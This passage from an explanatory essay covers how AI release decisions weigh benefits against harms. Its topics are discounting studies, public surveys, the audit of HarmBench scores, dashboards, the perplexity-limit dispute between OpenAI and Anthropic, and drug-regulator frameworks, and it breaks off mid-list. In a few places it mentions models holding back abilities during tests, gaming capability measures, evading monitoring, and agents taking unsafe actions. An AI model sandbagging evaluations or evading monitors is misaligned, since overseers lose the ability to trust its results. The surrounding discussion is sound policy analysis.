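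This matters for AI release because the victim of a late harm usually doesn't expect it. A person who will lose their savings to an AI-assisted fraud in four years feels no dread of it today. If dread makes people reluctant to discount losses, they may be less reluctant when the harm will fall on strangers. Hardisty and Weber cite earlier work suggesting that people discount hypothetical outcomes for themselves and for others at similar rates, but that work did not concern catastrophes.

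### What these rates would do to the worked example

The difference between gains and losses is large enough to change which of the three plans is chosen. The table applies the parameters from Hardisty and Weber's first study to each plan's yearly benefits, routine harms and expected late loss.

| Discounting | Open now | Window | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.35 for benefits and harms | 17.1 | 15.6 | 6.5 |
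| k = 0.35 for benefits, k = 0.06 for harms | 9.8 | 12.3 | 5.7 |

If people discounted harms at the same rate as benefits, immediate publication would be the best option. With the lower rate for harms, "Window" is best, because the late loss keeps 77% of its weight after five years instead of 36%. The calculation applies answers about a $250 prize to a much bigger decision, so the totals mean little. But it does show that an analyst who applies the public's discount rate for gains to harms can pick the wrong plan by the public's own standards.

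Impatience also depends on the kind of benefit. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang estimated present bias, the extra discount people apply to any reward that isn't immediate. By their estimate, a delayed reward keeps about 94% of its value if it is money and 75% if it is something else, before ordinary yearly discounting. Access to a useful model is not money, so the public may resent even a short wait more than experiments with money suggest.

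How people value a delay also depends on when they first expected to receive the benefit. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it at once, while people who expected it at once demanded $126 to wait a year. A developer that announces a model and then holds it back so that defenders can use it first is imposing a delay. If it first announces the public release date and then gives defenders early access, the public may object less to the same schedule. Answers to a survey about defender-first windows could therefore be quite different depending on which date is mentioned first.

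People also care about the order of good and bad periods. In an experiment that Frederick and colleagues cite, between 82% and 92% of respondents preferred headaches that eased over time to headaches that grew worse, although the total pain was the same. Most people prefer a rising wage to a falling one with the same total, even after researchers explain that the falling wage would let them spend more every year. A release that brings its benefits early and its harm late gets worse over time, which is the pattern people dislike in both cases.

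### Size makes less difference than it should

A person who cared about outcomes in proportion to their size would pay more to prevent a bigger harm. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Economists call this weak response to size scope insensitivity. Critics pointed out that every version of the survey described the birds as a tiny share of the population, from much less than 1% to about 2%, so some respondents may reasonably have seen little difference.

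The same thing happens with human lives. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk from the disease and 100,000 when 290,000 were. Respondents were judging the proportion saved, so each life counted for less when more people were at risk.

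One reason is that the answers may not be valuations. Hardisty and Weber note that people who put a price on an environmental change are often expressing how strongly they feel about the subject, or what they think a fair contribution would be. In a pretest with 180 people, those who thought nobody should trade air quality for money valued the same change three to four times as highly as those who saw nothing wrong with such trades.

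Insensitivity to size can push a release decision either way. Suppose a reviewer in the worked example scores the late losses of 100 and 40 both at 70. Without discounting, "Open now" is then worth 33 and "Window" 28, so the reviewer publishes at once and overlooks the protection the window offers. A reviewer who scores the harms accurately but both benefits at 45 would choose "Window" by 36 to 25, a much wider margin than the true 31 to 30.

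Harms also count for more than benefits of similar size, though how much more depends on the scenario. In Hardisty and Weber's first study, only 10% of participants preferred three weeks of cleaner air to receiving $250, but 42% would have paid $250 to avoid three weeks of dirtier air. In the second study, which used different air quality questions and participants from polluted areas, the shares were 65% and 63%.

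### Seeing options side by side

Whether people notice size depends partly on whether they have anything to compare it with. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary ($27 versus $19), but those who saw only one offered more for the smaller ($24 versus $20).

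Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Seeing the options side by side helps people judge the number of entries, so that number begins to influence their choice.

A release committee that votes on one proposed launch is like someone judging a single dictionary. Without an alternative for comparison, it is hard to judge the size of a model's benefit or the number of systems that defenders could repair in three months. A vivid example of misuse found in testing is easy to judge, like the torn cover. If the committee compares all the release options together, the hard-to-judge quantities should get more weight.

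But comparison can make a small difference look important because it is the only visible one, and its results depend on who picks the alternatives. It also doesn't remove every inconsistency. Frederick and colleagues report that the gap in discount rates between $10 and $1,000 grew when the same people judged both amounts in quick succession, and the gap between gains and losses also grew slightly. The participants apparently thought that different rates were right. Frederick and colleagues conclude that many departures from the standard economic model are not mistakes, since people don't want to change their answers when the departures are pointed out. Insensitivity to the number of deaths is harder to defend this way, because few people would say that the number doesn't matter.

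### Perceived benefit lowers perceived risk

People's judgements of benefit and harm are linked, even though a comparison of release options treats the two separately. People who rate a technology as highly beneficial tend to rate it as low in risk, although activities with large benefits often carry large risks.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson tested why people who see more benefit in a technology tend to see less risk. They proposed that people base both ratings on a general feeling about the technology. In one experiment, participants who had to answer quickly showed a stronger inverse link between the ratings than those with more time, which fits the idea that the feeling is a shortcut. In another, participants read a text about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives that gave information on only the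 risks or only the benefits. This tended to move their rating of the other as well. For example, those who read that the benefits were high tended to see less risk, although the text contained nothing about risk.

Some of this may be sensible inference, since a reader might suppose that a technology with large benefits has attracted careful engineering and regulation. That reasoning doesn't apply to a new dual-use AI model, whose benefits and dangers come from the same abilities.

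The link is a problem for any method that asks a panel to score benefit and harm separately. If a committee hears a presentation on a model's medical promise and then rates its misuse risk, the two scores aren't independent, and multi-criteria decision analysis will count the same enthusiasm twice. Having different people score benefit and harm, each without seeing the other side's material, would reduce the problem. The developer still has to choose people who don't already have strong feelings about the model.

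### Public preferences about AI

The largest recent experiment on AI policy is a conjoint study, in which respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random so that researchers can isolate each feature's effect. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or promote technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

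Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the effect of either other feature. In roughly 43% of pairs both proposals had the same objective, so the objective could not affect the choice. These figures imply that when one proposal favored safety and the other innovation, respondents chose safety about 60% of the time.

The preference for safety appeared in all seven countries, though it was not statistically significant in China. It was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly. It was weaker among "elite" respondents, whom Lundgren and Tallberg define by high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. Of all the groups in these results, this one is the closest to the people who decide on releases, but it is still very different from them because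 it includes anyone who meets those criteria, such as a well-paid dentist.

The wording may have slightly increased support for the safety option, which mentions people while the innovation option doesn't. "Innovation" is also broad enough to cover both a better photo filter and a new cancer drug. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to correct for this by opening each topic with a balanced account of benefits and risks, but they didn't tell respondents how large the benefit was, how likely the harm was or when either would arrive.

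For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues showed 488 Germans a story in June 2025 in which a tenant and a landlord both consult AI about their rights, fail to agree, and then have another AI tool settle the dispute without a human judge. Respondents listed risks and benefits in their own words and rated from 1 to 5 whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

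Respondents' average balance score was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for settling the dispute. The scores were almost the same even though European law puts AI mediation in the high-risk category and leaves legal advice outside it. Respondents' reasons differed. Errors were the most common worry for both uses, but the lack of a human element ranked third for advice and second for mediation. People named procedural help as the main benefit of advice and saved time as the main benefit of mediation.

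The best predictor of a favourable rating was the belief that AI is fair, with standardised effects of 0.23 and 0.26. Beliefs about the fairness of German courts made no significant difference, so respondents don't seem to have been comparing AI with the existing alternative, as a marginal-risk calculation would. All the predictors together explained only about 11% of the variation. Some respondents wrote that they would accept AI only if lawyers stayed involved, a condition that a yes-or-no question about releasing a tool would not record.

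Opinions also change with time. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that public acceptance of AI fell between two waves of a representative Swiss survey, which used the same questions before and after generative AI became popular. A developer that based a release policy on the first wave would soon have overestimated public acceptance.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

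No published experiment appears to have varied both harm timing and benefit size for an AI release. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to make respondents choose between earlier access to a model and lower risk, and no experiment appears to have studied people who make release decisions. The claim that a decision-maker would accept an early, limited harm for a large benefit but refuse a late, irreversible one is therefore an extrapolation from studies of lottery prizes, parking fines and poor air quality.

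Researchers could run such an experiment fairly simply by describing six releases that combine three harm timings (at once, steady or late) with a small or large benefit, while keeping the total harm and its probability fixed. They would have to state the probability, because people often assume that a distant event is less likely. Half the participants would judge one release each and half would compare several, which would show how much comparing releases changes the answers. Recruitment would be hard because few people sit on release committees. Each would have to judge many cases, and they might answer with their employer's reputation in mind.

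### What stated preferences can contribute

Ruggeri and colleagues, like Hardisty and Weber, cite studies in which people discounted real and hypothetical money in much the same way, so answers to hypothetical questions are better evidence than they may seem. However, researchers can't make that comparison for an irreversible catastrophe, and people who answer a question about an epidemic face no consequences for their choice.

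The exact numbers vary between studies, even for money. Hardisty and Weber asked about the same $250 prize in two of their three studies. Participants judged it equivalent to $337.50 a year later in one and $395 in the other, perhaps because the order and wording of the options had changed or because the second group was richer. In all three studies, the order of the questions affected the answers. Hardisty and Weber therefore warn against reading their results as people's true discount rates and use them only to compare the influence of different factors.

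An average discount rate from experiments is also a poor input for a policy model. Matousek and colleagues' 33% is close to the 35% in Commey's model of release, but it measures how impatient people are about payments, mostly to themselves. That rate implies that a disaster in 2046 hardly matters, and few of the people who gave those answers would agree. A survey of habits can't show whether anyone should discount such a harm.

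Surveys are more useful for finding out what people want a decision to take into account. Kieslich and colleagues collected 17 kinds of risk from AI legal advice, including some that a technical review could miss, such as a surge in lawsuits once anyone can draft a complaint. Surveys can also show whether the public would accept a policy. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules in line with public preferences are more likely to be trusted and to last, which gives a developer or regulator a practical reason to consider a 12-point preference for safety.

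A developer can't use the same 12 points to decide how long a defender-first window should be. That depends on how fast defenders work and how soon attackers find a substitute, and respondents can't know either. The figure also doesn't show how much benefit would offset a given harm, because respondents chose between two labels without quantities. To set swing weights, a developer would have to ask people about actual gaps, such as a year's delay against a fall in the probability of a disaster from 10% to 5%. It would also have to ask the people likely to bear the harm, who for open weights may live in countries where nobody has run a survey.

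## Tests of single scores against profiles

A single score combines all the axes of a model's measured benefits and harms into one number, while a profile reports each axis separately. The score is quick to read and always gives a ranking. The profile shows the trade-offs but may leave decision-makers unable to choose.

Arguments about single scores and profiles often confuse three questions: whether a score measures one thing, whether it helps someone choose well, and which format decision-makers prefer. A school average combines maths and French, but an employer may still find it useful. People may also prefer a format that leads them to worse choices. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of AI models or consumer products, and nobody appears to have tested the two formats on release options.

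### Whether a safety score measures one thing

HarmBench is a set of about 400 requests that test whether a model refuses to do something harmful. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., October 2026) audited the version used by HELM Safety, a leaderboard hosted at Stanford that averages five sets of tests into one safety score. Four of the five test something like refusal, but the average model passes 92% to 94% of the items on three of those, so they barely distinguish models. Only the fourth, HarmBench, still distinguishes them, with an average pass rate of 67%.

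The audit covered 81 models and 398 items. Of the items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place a harmful request inside a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Two AI judges had scored every answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks.

Stewart and colleagues analysed the results with item response theory, which psychologists use to study exams. It estimates an ability for each model, plus a difficulty for each item and how sharply that item separates strong models from weak ones. These estimates give the chance that a given model passes a given item. If refusing harmful requests is a single trait, one ability per model should predict the results about as well as several. Five times, they hid a random fifth of the results, made the estimates from the rest, and predicted the hidden part.

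The audit measured prediction errors by log-loss, which falls as the predictions give more probability to what happened. The best version with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322. A version with a separate ability for each type of item had 0.258 and did better in all five rounds. This means the typical probability given to the true result rose from about 72% to 77%. A version with seven abilities, one for each subject area such as cybercrime or misinformation, did almost the same (0.255), so the audit shows that one dimension is too few but not how many there are.

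The copyright items differ most from the rest. Whether a model can recite a protected text depends largely on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with whether it refuses a dangerous request. When Stewart and colleagues removed those items, using two abilities still gave better results than using one in every round, but by much less (0.278 against 0.293). Copyright therefore seems to account for most of the problem with using a single score.

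HarmBench's mixture of copyright requests and other requests can mislead someone who cares about dangerous misuse. Two models that each pass 267 of the 398 items get the same score, but the first might refuse all 100 copyright requests and 167 of the other 298 (56%), while the second refuses no copyright requests and 267 of the other 298 (90%).

Mixing item types can also create apparent differences between companies. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models and found 13 items on which models of equal overall refusal ability performed differently depending on the company. When they matched the models within each item type, only one such item remained. They caution that this matching can also hide real differences between the companies.

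The 81 models are a convenience sample, and many come from the same few developers, so they aren't independent. The results also depend on two AI judges and a strict pass mark. Even so, the audit is evidence against treating the HarmBench score as a measure of one trait. The score may still be useful for ranking models, because those that refuse direct requests also tend to refuse requests set in a scenario (the two abilities correlate at 0.785).

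### Reducing a profile to one choice

A buyer comparing several AI models may have a table of test results without knowing how much each result should count. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, a paper from MITRE, proposes a method for this case called preference sampling:

1. Draw a random set of weights, one for each characteristic, that add up to 100%.
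2. For each model, multiply the results by the weights and add them up.
3. Record which model has the highest total.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and give each model a score equal to the share of draws it won.

The buyer then picks the model with the largest share. A buyer who cares more about privacy can adjust the draws so that privacy usually gets a higher weight, and can adjust them further if more confident.

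Steinle tried the method on two published sets of results, one with 21 models and one with 8. The method always cut the candidates to a single model, while removing dominated models left at least 11 of the 21 and 7 of the 8.

This comparison favours preference sampling by construction, because one model must win the most draws unless there is an exact tie, even if all the candidates are poor. Steinle also shows that the method responds to the buyer's priorities. In both sets, it selected GPT-4 when the draws were weighted towards robustness and Llama 2 when they were weighted towards privacy. Neither result shows that the choice is a good one. Showing that would require an independent outcome, such as which model caused a buyer fewer problems over a year of use.

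The method is open to doubt when results are close. GPT-4 won the larger set with about 45% of the draws, so more than half of the sampled weightings favoured some other model. A tiny lead also counts as a full win, as when GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 71.9 to 71.8 in one of Steinle's weightings. Ernie had the second-best plain average in the larger set but won 0.0% of the draws. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise models that often come second.

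Six of the 11 undominated models in the larger set never won, even in runs of up to 100 million draws. Steinle infers that surviving the dominance test is a poor sign of trustworthiness. However, a weighted sum can never select some sensible compromises. Suppose three options score 100 and 0, 45 and 45, and 0 and 100 on two axes. None is dominated, but under any weights one of the extreme options scores at least 50 and beats the middle one. A committee that required at least 40 on both axes would choose the middle option.

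Another weakness of preference sampling is that its results can change when the same harms are divided into a different number of axes. With the multi-criteria scores given earlier for the three release plans and no tilt in the draws, "Restricted" wins 56% of the draws, "Window" 34% and "Open now" 10%, although "Window" has the highest expected value. Two of the three axes are harms, so the random weights put two thirds of the total on harm on average. If the developer merges the two harms into one axis, using the 10% probability of the bad state, "Window" wins 34.5% of the draws, "Restricted" 34.2% and "Open now" 31.3%. Steinle faced a similar difficulty because one of the two frameworks splits robustness into three characteristics and the other has only one.

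### Matrices, colours and letters

Many organisations use a coarser summary called a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell carries a rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because very different risks often fall into the same cell.

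A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose analysts measure likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and split each at 0.5. They rate a hazard low if it is below 0.5 on both and medium if it is above 0.5 on only one. Cox considers hazards whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is rated medium and has an expected loss of 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both is rated low, but its expected loss is about 0.14, more than twice as much. Among these hazards, every one rated low has a larger expected loss than every one rated medium, so a manager would set priorities better at random than by following the ratings.

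AI harms may follow a similar pattern, since fraud is common but each case does limited damage, while an engineered epidemic would be rare but enormous. A matrix is therefore likely to be least reliable for the comparison that matters most in a release decision. It also leaves out the timing of harm, so a loss next month and the same loss in ten years fall into the same cell.

One well-supported advantage of labels is that they help people use numbers they can't otherwise interpret. In *Bringing Meaning to Numbers*, Ellen Peters and colleagues (2009) added dividing lines and words such as "poor" and "excellent" to figures on the quality of medical care. People then gave the figures more weight in their decisions, and those less comfortable with numbers relied less on their mood. Hsee's experiment with the music dictionaries also suggested this advantage.

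Food labels allow a more direct comparison of formats. Manon Egnell and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, had about 12,000 people in 12 countries rank products by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of five. Nutri-Score, a single coloured letter from A to E, improved the rankings most. A label that colours each nutrient separately came second, and a row of figures for each nutrient came last. The task favoured Nutri-Score because participants had to give one overall ranking. A shopper with high blood pressure, who needs to know about salt, would learn little from the letter.

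The advantage also shrinks outside the laboratory. In *Effects of Front-of-Pack Labels on the Nutritional Quality of Supermarket Food Purchases*, Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of label on food in 60 French supermarkets and found effects on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Nutri-Score again did best. These results suggest that a colour or letter works better than a plain table when readers are hurried and inexpert, though perhaps not by much. A release committee has more time and needs to see the trade-offs, so the findings apply to it only weakly.

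### Whether a detailed risk report changes choices

The closest experiment on AI models concerns written reports. Developers usually describe a model in a model card, a short document about its uses, training and limits. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) analysed 450,000 model cards and found that only 14% mentioned risks, and that 96% of those copied the text from a small set of other cards. They built a tool that drafts a risk report from the original cards and 649 reported incidents. The report lists a model's risks in order of priority, links them to particular uses and suggests ways to reduce them.

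In a first study, 50 AI developers had to argue for adopting a model in a hiring system, and 74% preferred the new risk report to an ordinary model card for this task. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 60% to 84%. In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for tasks in the media industry. According to Rao and colleagues, all three groups gave better arguments and made more cautious decisions when they had the risk report, and they preferred it to the model card.

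It makes sense to measure the quality of arguments when nobody knows which model is right, and better arguments would help a release committee that may have to defend its decision later. But more cautious decisions aren't necessarily more accurate. In the worked example, a committee that became more cautious might improve its choice by moving from "Open now" to "Window", or lose more than half the expected value by moving from "Window" to "Restricted". Rao and colleagues also tested their own tool against model cards, which often include nothing about risk. The study therefore shows the value of specific information about risks, but it doesn't compare profiles with scores, because neither document reduces the model to a number.

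### What decision-makers prefer

No published study appears to have given people who decide on AI releases both a single score and a profile of the same options and recorded which they preferred. The 74% preference among practitioners in the first study by Rao and colleagues was between two documents, for a task other than release.

Recommendations from designers are much easier to find, and they usually favour the designer's own format. Steinle recommends one score. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis says it is confident that its index, which combines nine tests, is a more useful synthesis than any other available metric. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) recommend a profile in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. Each gives reasons, but these don't show whether a board member or a regulator would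 rather read a single score or a profile.

### Eight dimensions and three vetoes

Raza and colleagues at the Vector Institute in Toronto argue that capability tests can dominate an average and hide weak safety. Their profile has eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Evaluators score each test in its own way, then convert the result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). For a measure such as accuracy, 80% or more is scored 4 and less than 20% is scored 0. Every score has a confidence interval, and a dimension that can't be tested is marked "not applicable" instead of 0.

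The framework includes three veto thresholds:

| Test result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The model has probably seen 40% or more of a benchmark during training | Evaluators discard that benchmark |
| An AI agent takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time | Safety falls to band 0, and evaluators flag the system as unsuitable for deployment in the tested conditions |
| An agent asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of high-impact actions | Oversight can't rise above band 1 |

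Someone who needs one number for a decision may still calculate a weighted total. Raza and colleagues require that person to declare the weights before scoring, record them and justify them for the intended use. The rule is useful whatever the format because it prevents a team from choosing weights that make its preferred option win.

Test results are noisy, so a veto can rule out the wrong agents. If evaluators observe 100 actions, an agent whose true rate of unsafe actions is 16% would reach the 20% limit about one time in six, and an agent with a true rate of 24% would fall below it about one time in seven. The confidence interval would show a careful reader this uncertainty, but the limit is a single figure. Evaluators could reduce the errors by observing more actions when an agent scores near the limit, or by applying the veto whenever the upper end of the interval crosses the limit,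 which would make the veto stricter.

Raza and colleagues call empirical testing of the framework an essential next step, so there is no evidence yet that its users make better decisions. The framework also describes a system rather than how that system is released. A model with published weights and the same model on the developer's servers would differ on oversight and perhaps safety, but no dimension covers when a harm arrives or whether anyone can reverse it.

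A developer can apply the same structure to release plans by scoring benefit, routine harm and late loss separately and vetoing any plan whose late loss is too high. In the worked example, a limit of 50 on late loss in the bad state rules out "Open now", and "Window" then wins because it has the highest benefit of the remaining plans. Any limit from 40 up to just under 100 gives the same result, while a limit below 40 leaves only "Restricted". The committee can then discuss whether a loss of 40 is tolerable, which is an easier question than whether late loss deserves a weight of 19%.

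### A dashboard with an adjustable weight

A dashboard can show a score and also let readers see the evidence for it. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents one built around the four risks that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI prioritises: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It covers 18 models and 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Users can open any rating to see which benchmarks it is based on.

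Emmerson and colleagues reworded each item in several ways and also placed it in a simulated workplace. Users can score a model by its average over these versions or by its worst result on each item. Scores drop by 14 to 37 points under the worst-case setting. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B are nearly equal on average, at 72.4 and 72.3, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3. A developer worried about determined attackers, who can try many wordings, should give more weight to the worst-case scores. But taking the worst of several results magnifies any error in grading or rewording. A human checker judged that only 83% of the sampled rewrites kept the original harm, and only 67% of those about manipulation.

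The user can also set how much a model's capability counts against it. If s is the safety score, c is the capability score and w is the weight on capability, the dashboard calculates

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

This is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the parts instead of adding them, so a very low value on either part sharply lowers the total. With equal weights, values of 99 and 1 give about 10, while their ordinary average is 50.

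In an invented example, model A is safer in tests and more capable than model B. Model A has s = 90 and c = 60, and model B has s = 70 and c = 20.

| Weight on capability (w) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
| 0.25 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 74.8 |

The order reverses at a weight of about 0.27. At 0, the score reflects only how the models behave in tests. A higher weight makes sense if the reader expects someone to break the safeguards, since a more capable model can then do more damage. The slider setting therefore reflects how long the user expects the safeguards to hold, though the user may not realize this. For release decisions, the weight should be higher for open weights than for hosted access.

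This formula counts capability only as a danger, although capability also produces the benefits of a release. A developer would need to add benefit as a separate axis before using the dashboard score to choose between options. The capability figures come from version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, which has since reached version 5.0.1, and a new version could change the ranking of models whose behaviour hasn't changed.

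The dashboard also gives letter grades, which have the weakness that Cox found in risk matrices. In a published snapshot, Anthropic's 73.3 for cyber offence and OpenAI's 67.9 both earn a B despite the 5.4-point gap, while Anthropic's overall 73.5, only 0.2 points above its cyber offence score, earns a B+. The dashboard shows the number beside each letter, which mostly solves the problem.

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score meant, but only 10 that they understood what it did not represent. The sample is small, and people often overrate their own understanding, but the difference is large. It suggests that readers could also misunderstand the limits of a summary a company publishes to justify a release.

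### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, two leading AI companies disagreed about whether one number could be the basis for a common limit on AI development. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers compare their progress using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives each token that actually comes next a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, and better predictions lower it. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

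Pachocki regards better prediction as the main source of new and surprising abilities, so a measure based on it should track general intelligence even if AI systems take over much of the research. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the first threshold should depend on reliable monitoring, with perplexity used alongside other evaluations, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

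Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses of perplexity that Pachocki conceded. Laboratories test on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses gains from later stages of training, especially from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, so progress will look slower near that value even though each small gain brings a larger jump in intelligence.

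Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model is rewarded for good answers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index from the research group Epoch AI.

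| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equal on loss but 22 points apart on capability. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on perplexity although they are almost three years apart.

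Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, explains that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong, and so stay under a limit while giving up almost nothing. His third is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't act as people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

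The first objection is the strongest, because it rests on published figures and Pachocki accepts the point. The others are plausible predictions about how companies would respond to a rule that doesn't exist yet. But companies can also game a capability score, by stopping training just short of a threshold or holding back a model's abilities during a test. A capability score is also an average over many tasks, so Stewart and colleagues' doubts about HarmBench could apply to it.

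Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the headlines implied. Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone, and Kaplan would keep it alongside the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Combining measures works better on the figures above. Suppose a profile had two veto thresholds, invented here for illustration, and stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145. It would stop both GPT-4.5 and o3 and let GPT-4o and o1 through, which neither threshold could do alone.

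A developer could use Kaplan's perplexity rule to decide when to pause and review, but not to choose a release option, because a model has the same perplexity whether the developer publishes its weights or shows it to ten security firms. Another of Kaplan's proposals does restrict a release option. Under it, a company would delay internal use of a new frontier model before letting it help build its successor.

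## The record of medicines regulators

Medicines regulators also have to choose between a profile and a single score, and have tried both on real drugs. A drug may help patients within months, while a rare side effect may appear only after thousands of people have taken it for years. The US and European agencies both settled on a profile supported by calculations.

### The FDA's framework

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a drug only if it is safe and effective for its labelled use. Every drug can cause harm, so "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. In 2012 Congress told the agency to use a structured framework for this judgement, without changing the standard for approval. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), which is non-binding advice to drug companies, describes the agency's current approach.

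The framework is a table with four rows and an overall conclusion at the bottom. One column lists the evidence and uncertainties, and the other gives the reviewers' conclusions and reasons. The right-hand column of the table below shows how each part could apply to an AI release.

| Part of the framework | What FDA reviewers consider | Possible equivalent for an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How severe the disease is and whom it affects | The problem the model would help to solve |
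| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work and what harm they do | What existing models and tools already do |
| Benefit | Size, certainty and duration of the effect, and who gains most | What the release option adds, for whom and for how long |
| Risk and risk management | Severity, likelihood and reversibility of harms, and ways to prevent them | Misuse and accidents, and what safeguards or withdrawal could prevent |
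| Conclusions regarding benefit-risk | The overall balance, including when benefits and risks occur | The choice among release options |

The factors in the top two rows determine how much risk is acceptable. The FDA tolerates more risk when patients have no other treatment, and less when a drug is given to healthy people to prevent disease. A one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal reaction might be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill.

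Reviewers consider the timing of benefits and harms in their overall conclusion. The FDA's example is a drug whose side effects begin soon after the first dose while its benefits take years to build up. The FDA gives no discount rate for such cases, but it asks whether patients can tell early on that a drug isn't helping them, because they can then stop taking it and avoid the later risk.

The FDA wants numbers for each benefit and harm, but it doesn't want reviewers to add them up. Its *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013) argues that assigning weights involves many judgements that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", that a complex model could hide a regulator's reasoning, and that such models suit yes-or-no decisions, whereas many approvals come with conditions. The last objection is weak, because analysts can score each set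 of conditions as a separate option.

Large drug companies disagreed and, according to Citeline's *Benefit-Risk Math*, had by 2019 pressed the agency for more than a decade to adopt a quantitative formula. Under the 2023 guidance, a combined analysis may help when the trade-offs are complex or the uncertainty is large, but it can only inform the decision.

### The European steps and the effects table

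The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the whole European Union. It bases its assessments on eight steps known as PrOACT-URL, which EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012) adapted from a general guide to decision-making. The name comes from the initials of the steps:

1. Problem: describe the drug, the disease and the decision.
2. Objectives: choose the favourable and unfavourable effects that matter.
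3. Alternatives: list the options, such as different doses or a placebo.
4. Consequences: record how each option performs on each effect.
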